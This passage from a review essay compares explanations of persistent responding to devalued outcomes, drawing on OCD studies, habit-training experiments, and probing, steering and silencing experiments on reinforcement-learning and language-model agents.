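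Poor knowledge of the outcomes may explain this result. On the questionnaire, the patients knew the correct keys about as well as the healthy participants did (average scores of 1.56 and 1.68 out of 2), and one patient said of the keys, "My hands knew what to do with those". But the patients knew much less about which fruits the keys earned (0.78 and 1.43, p < 0.001). Patients who knew more about the fruits showed a larger devaluation effect (r = 0.61), whereas knowledge of the keys did not predict the effect.

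Gillan and colleagues conclude that the patients with OCD had weak goal-directed control and therefore relied more on habit. They stress that their data do not show that the patients formed stronger habits. Nineteen of the 21 patients were taking psychiatric medication, so OCD alone may not explain the difference between the groups.

### Five attempts to create stronger habits

If strong habits cause persistence, longer training should increase it. The five failed attempts in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* tested this prediction. In one, 74 students learned to press a left or right pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist on the same side. One group had 2 training trials with each cue and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, which made pressing the pedal on that side pointless.

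The other experiments used loud noises, points and snacks, with longer training spread over two or three days. The two snack experiments were attempts to replicate the only published demonstration that extensive training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. In all five experiments, people still responded to some extent for the devalued outcomes, but longer training did not increase this responding.

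De Wit and colleagues conclude that these tests mainly measure goal-directed control, and that persistence in people with compulsive disorders probably reflects a weakness in that control. But they acknowledge that their argument also rests on null results. The training may have been too short to form habits. A diary study they cite found that people took 66 days on average to form one, with a range of 18 to 254. Most of the experiments also gave people a choice of responses, which may have kept them goal-directed.

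Brain imaging gives some support to their conclusion. In *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, patients' persistence was associated with unusually high activity in the caudate nucleus, a region that earlier studies had linked to goal-directed behaviour. The study suggests that a problem in the goal-directed system, rather than a faster build-up of habits, may explain the persistence. However, this association does not show that the caudate nucleus caused the persistence.

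Weak goal-directed control and habit may also work together. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a 2026 review, argues that weak control may give habits more influence. The two explanations still differ in what should restore sensitivity to devaluation.

A third explanation, besides strong habit and weak control, is that the action itself has become valuable. In *Action sequence learning, habits, and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2024), patients and healthy people practised sequences of actions on a smartphone every day for a month. Both groups reached a similar level of automaticity, and both adjusted when the sequences' monetary value changed. But when the choice depended on physical effort instead of money, the patients preferred the sequences they had practised. The study suggests they may have valued familiar actions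 for their own sake. An agent that keeps collecting keys after the chests lose their value could similarly value the act of collecting keys, so this explanation should be tested too.

### Knowledge tests for artificial agents

An experimenter can ask a language model which fruit it gets by going left, but the answer does not show that the model uses this knowledge when choosing. For an agent without language, the experimenter can set a new task in which only the berry is rewarding and see whether the agent goes right to get it. If it doesn't, it may not know that going right earns the berry, or it may know this and still act from habit.

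Another option is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from the values a network computes. The experimenter could train one probe to predict the coming fruit from the network's activity just before the agent moves, and a second, as a control, to predict it from the agent's raw input alone. If the second probe does equally well, the first may be computing the answer from information about the scene. Even if the first probe does clearly better, this shows only that the network contains the information. To find out whether the network uses it, the experimenter must alter that information inside the network and observe what the agent does.

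### Silencing the pathway from cue to response

Besides training length and outcome knowledge, Schulz and Scheuber use a third test to separate strong habit from weak goal-directed control. It is silencing, which means disabling the part of the network that links a cue directly to a response. Their predictions are:

| Explanation | Effect of training length | Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | After silencing the pathway from cue to response |
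|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Persists after both short and long training | Impaired | Still persists |
| Excess habit | Persists only after long training | Intact | Becomes sensitive to the outcome's value |

If excess habit makes an agent insensitive to devaluation, its knowledge of outcomes can guide its choice once the stimulus-response link is removed. Removing the link does not repair weak goal-directed control.

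Silencing also leaves a language model's input unchanged, so differences in text can't explain a change in its behaviour.

Animal experiments provide a precedent. Watson and colleagues report that impairing one part of a rat's striatum, a region deep in the brain, makes habitual behaviour goal-directed again, while impairing another part makes goal-directed behaviour habitual. Brain damage that only made rats less active would not produce both effects.

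### An agent with two networks

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, built an agent with two recurrent networks that receive the same input. A default network learns a simple policy that captures the agent's usual behaviour. A control network can override it and makes the final choice. In simplified form, training maximises

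reward − λ × (complexity of the default policy + difference between the two policies)

λ sets how strongly training favours simplicity. The complexity penalty makes the default network ignore information that seldom helps predict what the agent will do. The control network is penalised for departing from the default, so it overrides the default only when this earns enough extra reward.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained the agent to go to one of two places in a grid, depending on a cue. One place was the goal more often than the other. The intact agent could reach both, but after the researchers removed its control network, it ignored the cue and always went to the more frequent goal.

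They also trained it on a version of the two-step task. With certain settings, the control network's choices showed the usual planning pattern and the default network's choices looked model-free. Removing the control network weakened the planning pattern. The result shows that the two networks contributed differently to behaviour, but, as with other agents on this task, the pattern does not prove that the control network planned.

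Another experiment is closer to Schulz and Scheuber's silencing test. The agent first earned reward for an action, and then the reward stopped depending on it. The longer the original training lasted, the longer the agent kept performing the action, because the default network had learned the action and biased the control network towards it. Removing the default network reduced this inflexibility. However, the experiment changed the link between the action and the reward, not the value of the reward, so it was not a devaluation test.

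The division between the networks was less clear over a wider range of settings. The agent often showed mixed patterns in the two-step task, and either network could produce the planning-like pattern or the model-free one. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that part of an agent contains habits just because the designer intended it to.

### Changing plans inside a trained agent

Other research has looked for plans in networks without a separate planning component. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent was trained with a model-free method and had no explicit model of its environment.

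Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would later enter each square, and from which direction. Other probes predicted where the agent would push the boxes. The probes' predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent were improving its plan.

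They then changed these plans. A probe associates each prediction with a list of numbers w, and the researchers added w to the network's activity g at the chosen square:

g′ = g + w

The researchers used levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. In one of the agent's layers, they added the numbers for "never enter this square" at squares on the short route, and the numbers for moving along the long route at its start. The agent then solved 90% to 99% of 200 levels by the long route, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% when the researchers added random numbers of similar size. Changing the planned route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

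This is strong evidence that the plans guided the agent's actions. It does not show that the plans depended on what the outcome was worth, since an agent could plan a detailed route to an apple that it pursues out of habit. An experimenter could test for this dependence by devaluing the apple and checking whether the plan switches to the berry before the agent moves. The experimenter could then restore the old plan in one copy of the agent. If that copy goes to the apple while the others go to the berry, the devaluation probably affected behaviour by changing the plan.

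Changing an agent's internal representations can also redirect it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studied an agent that moved towards places whose internal representation resembled that of its goal. It often detoured through such places even when it went on to reach the goal. When the researchers changed the representations for one region, the agent avoided that region and found other routes. These experiments, which the paper calls preliminary, suggest that an agent may keep visiting a place because its network represents the place as similar to the goal. An experimenter who saw only the detours might think the agent valued the place itself.

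### When interventions fail or change the wrong thing

Information that a probe can read may be hard to change. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested this with the language model GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world. The researchers moved either the agent or its goal so that a different move became correct, then copied part of the network's activity from the changed situation into the original one. The model's move did not change in any of the 456 runs. This is weak evidence that the model did not use the information, because the researchers changed only one layer at a time and other layers may have carried the same information.

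*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a similar gap. A probe of a model's activity during reasoning could predict fairly well how strongly the model favoured one action (rank correlation 0.77), but the researchers could not reliably control the action by altering that activity. Skipping one component of a layer changed up to 29.2% of actions, which the researchers interpret as disruption because the intervention was not designed to produce any particular action.

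An intervention should change behaviour in the predicted direction. *ManipScope* (2026) replaced a robot-control network's representations of the near future with those from a situation with a different goal. The robot's planned joint movements changed, but they shifted towards the other goal by only 0.56 millimetres on average (95% interval −0.02 to 1.30), so the data do not establish that the intervention transferred the goal.

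Silencing can also impair the agent generally. Suppose an agent goes left on 90% of its moves whether the apple is good or worthless. The experimenter silences the suspected habit pathway in both a sham copy and a devalued copy. The table shows two possible results.

| | Left, apple good | Left, apple worthless | Devaluation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before silencing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Sensitivity restored | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
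| General damage | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

If the experimenter tested only the devalued copy, a fall from 0.90 to 0.30 in how often it went left could look like the end of a habit. The sham copy shows that the agent would have gone left less often even for a good apple. Schulz and Scheuber also recommend checking that unrelated abilities remain intact. Disabling random parts of the same size in other copies can show whether any damage of that size would have the same effect.

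The experimenter should choose which part to silence before looking at the devaluation results. In a large network, a search for parts whose removal reduces left moves in the devalued agent will probably find some, even if none of them carries a habit. It is better to identify the pathway before the apple is devalued, for example by finding the parts the action needs to follow the blue and red lights, and then test that pathway on new copies of the agent.

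Many networks may have no such separable pathway. The same weights may recognise the light, represent the apple and choose the action, so silencing them would disrupt all three. Schulz and Scheuber treat the silencing prediction as untested in such cases. The experimenter then has to rely on the effects of training length and on tests of outcome knowledge. For a language model, these results count as evidence only if forecasts based on the text did not already predict them.
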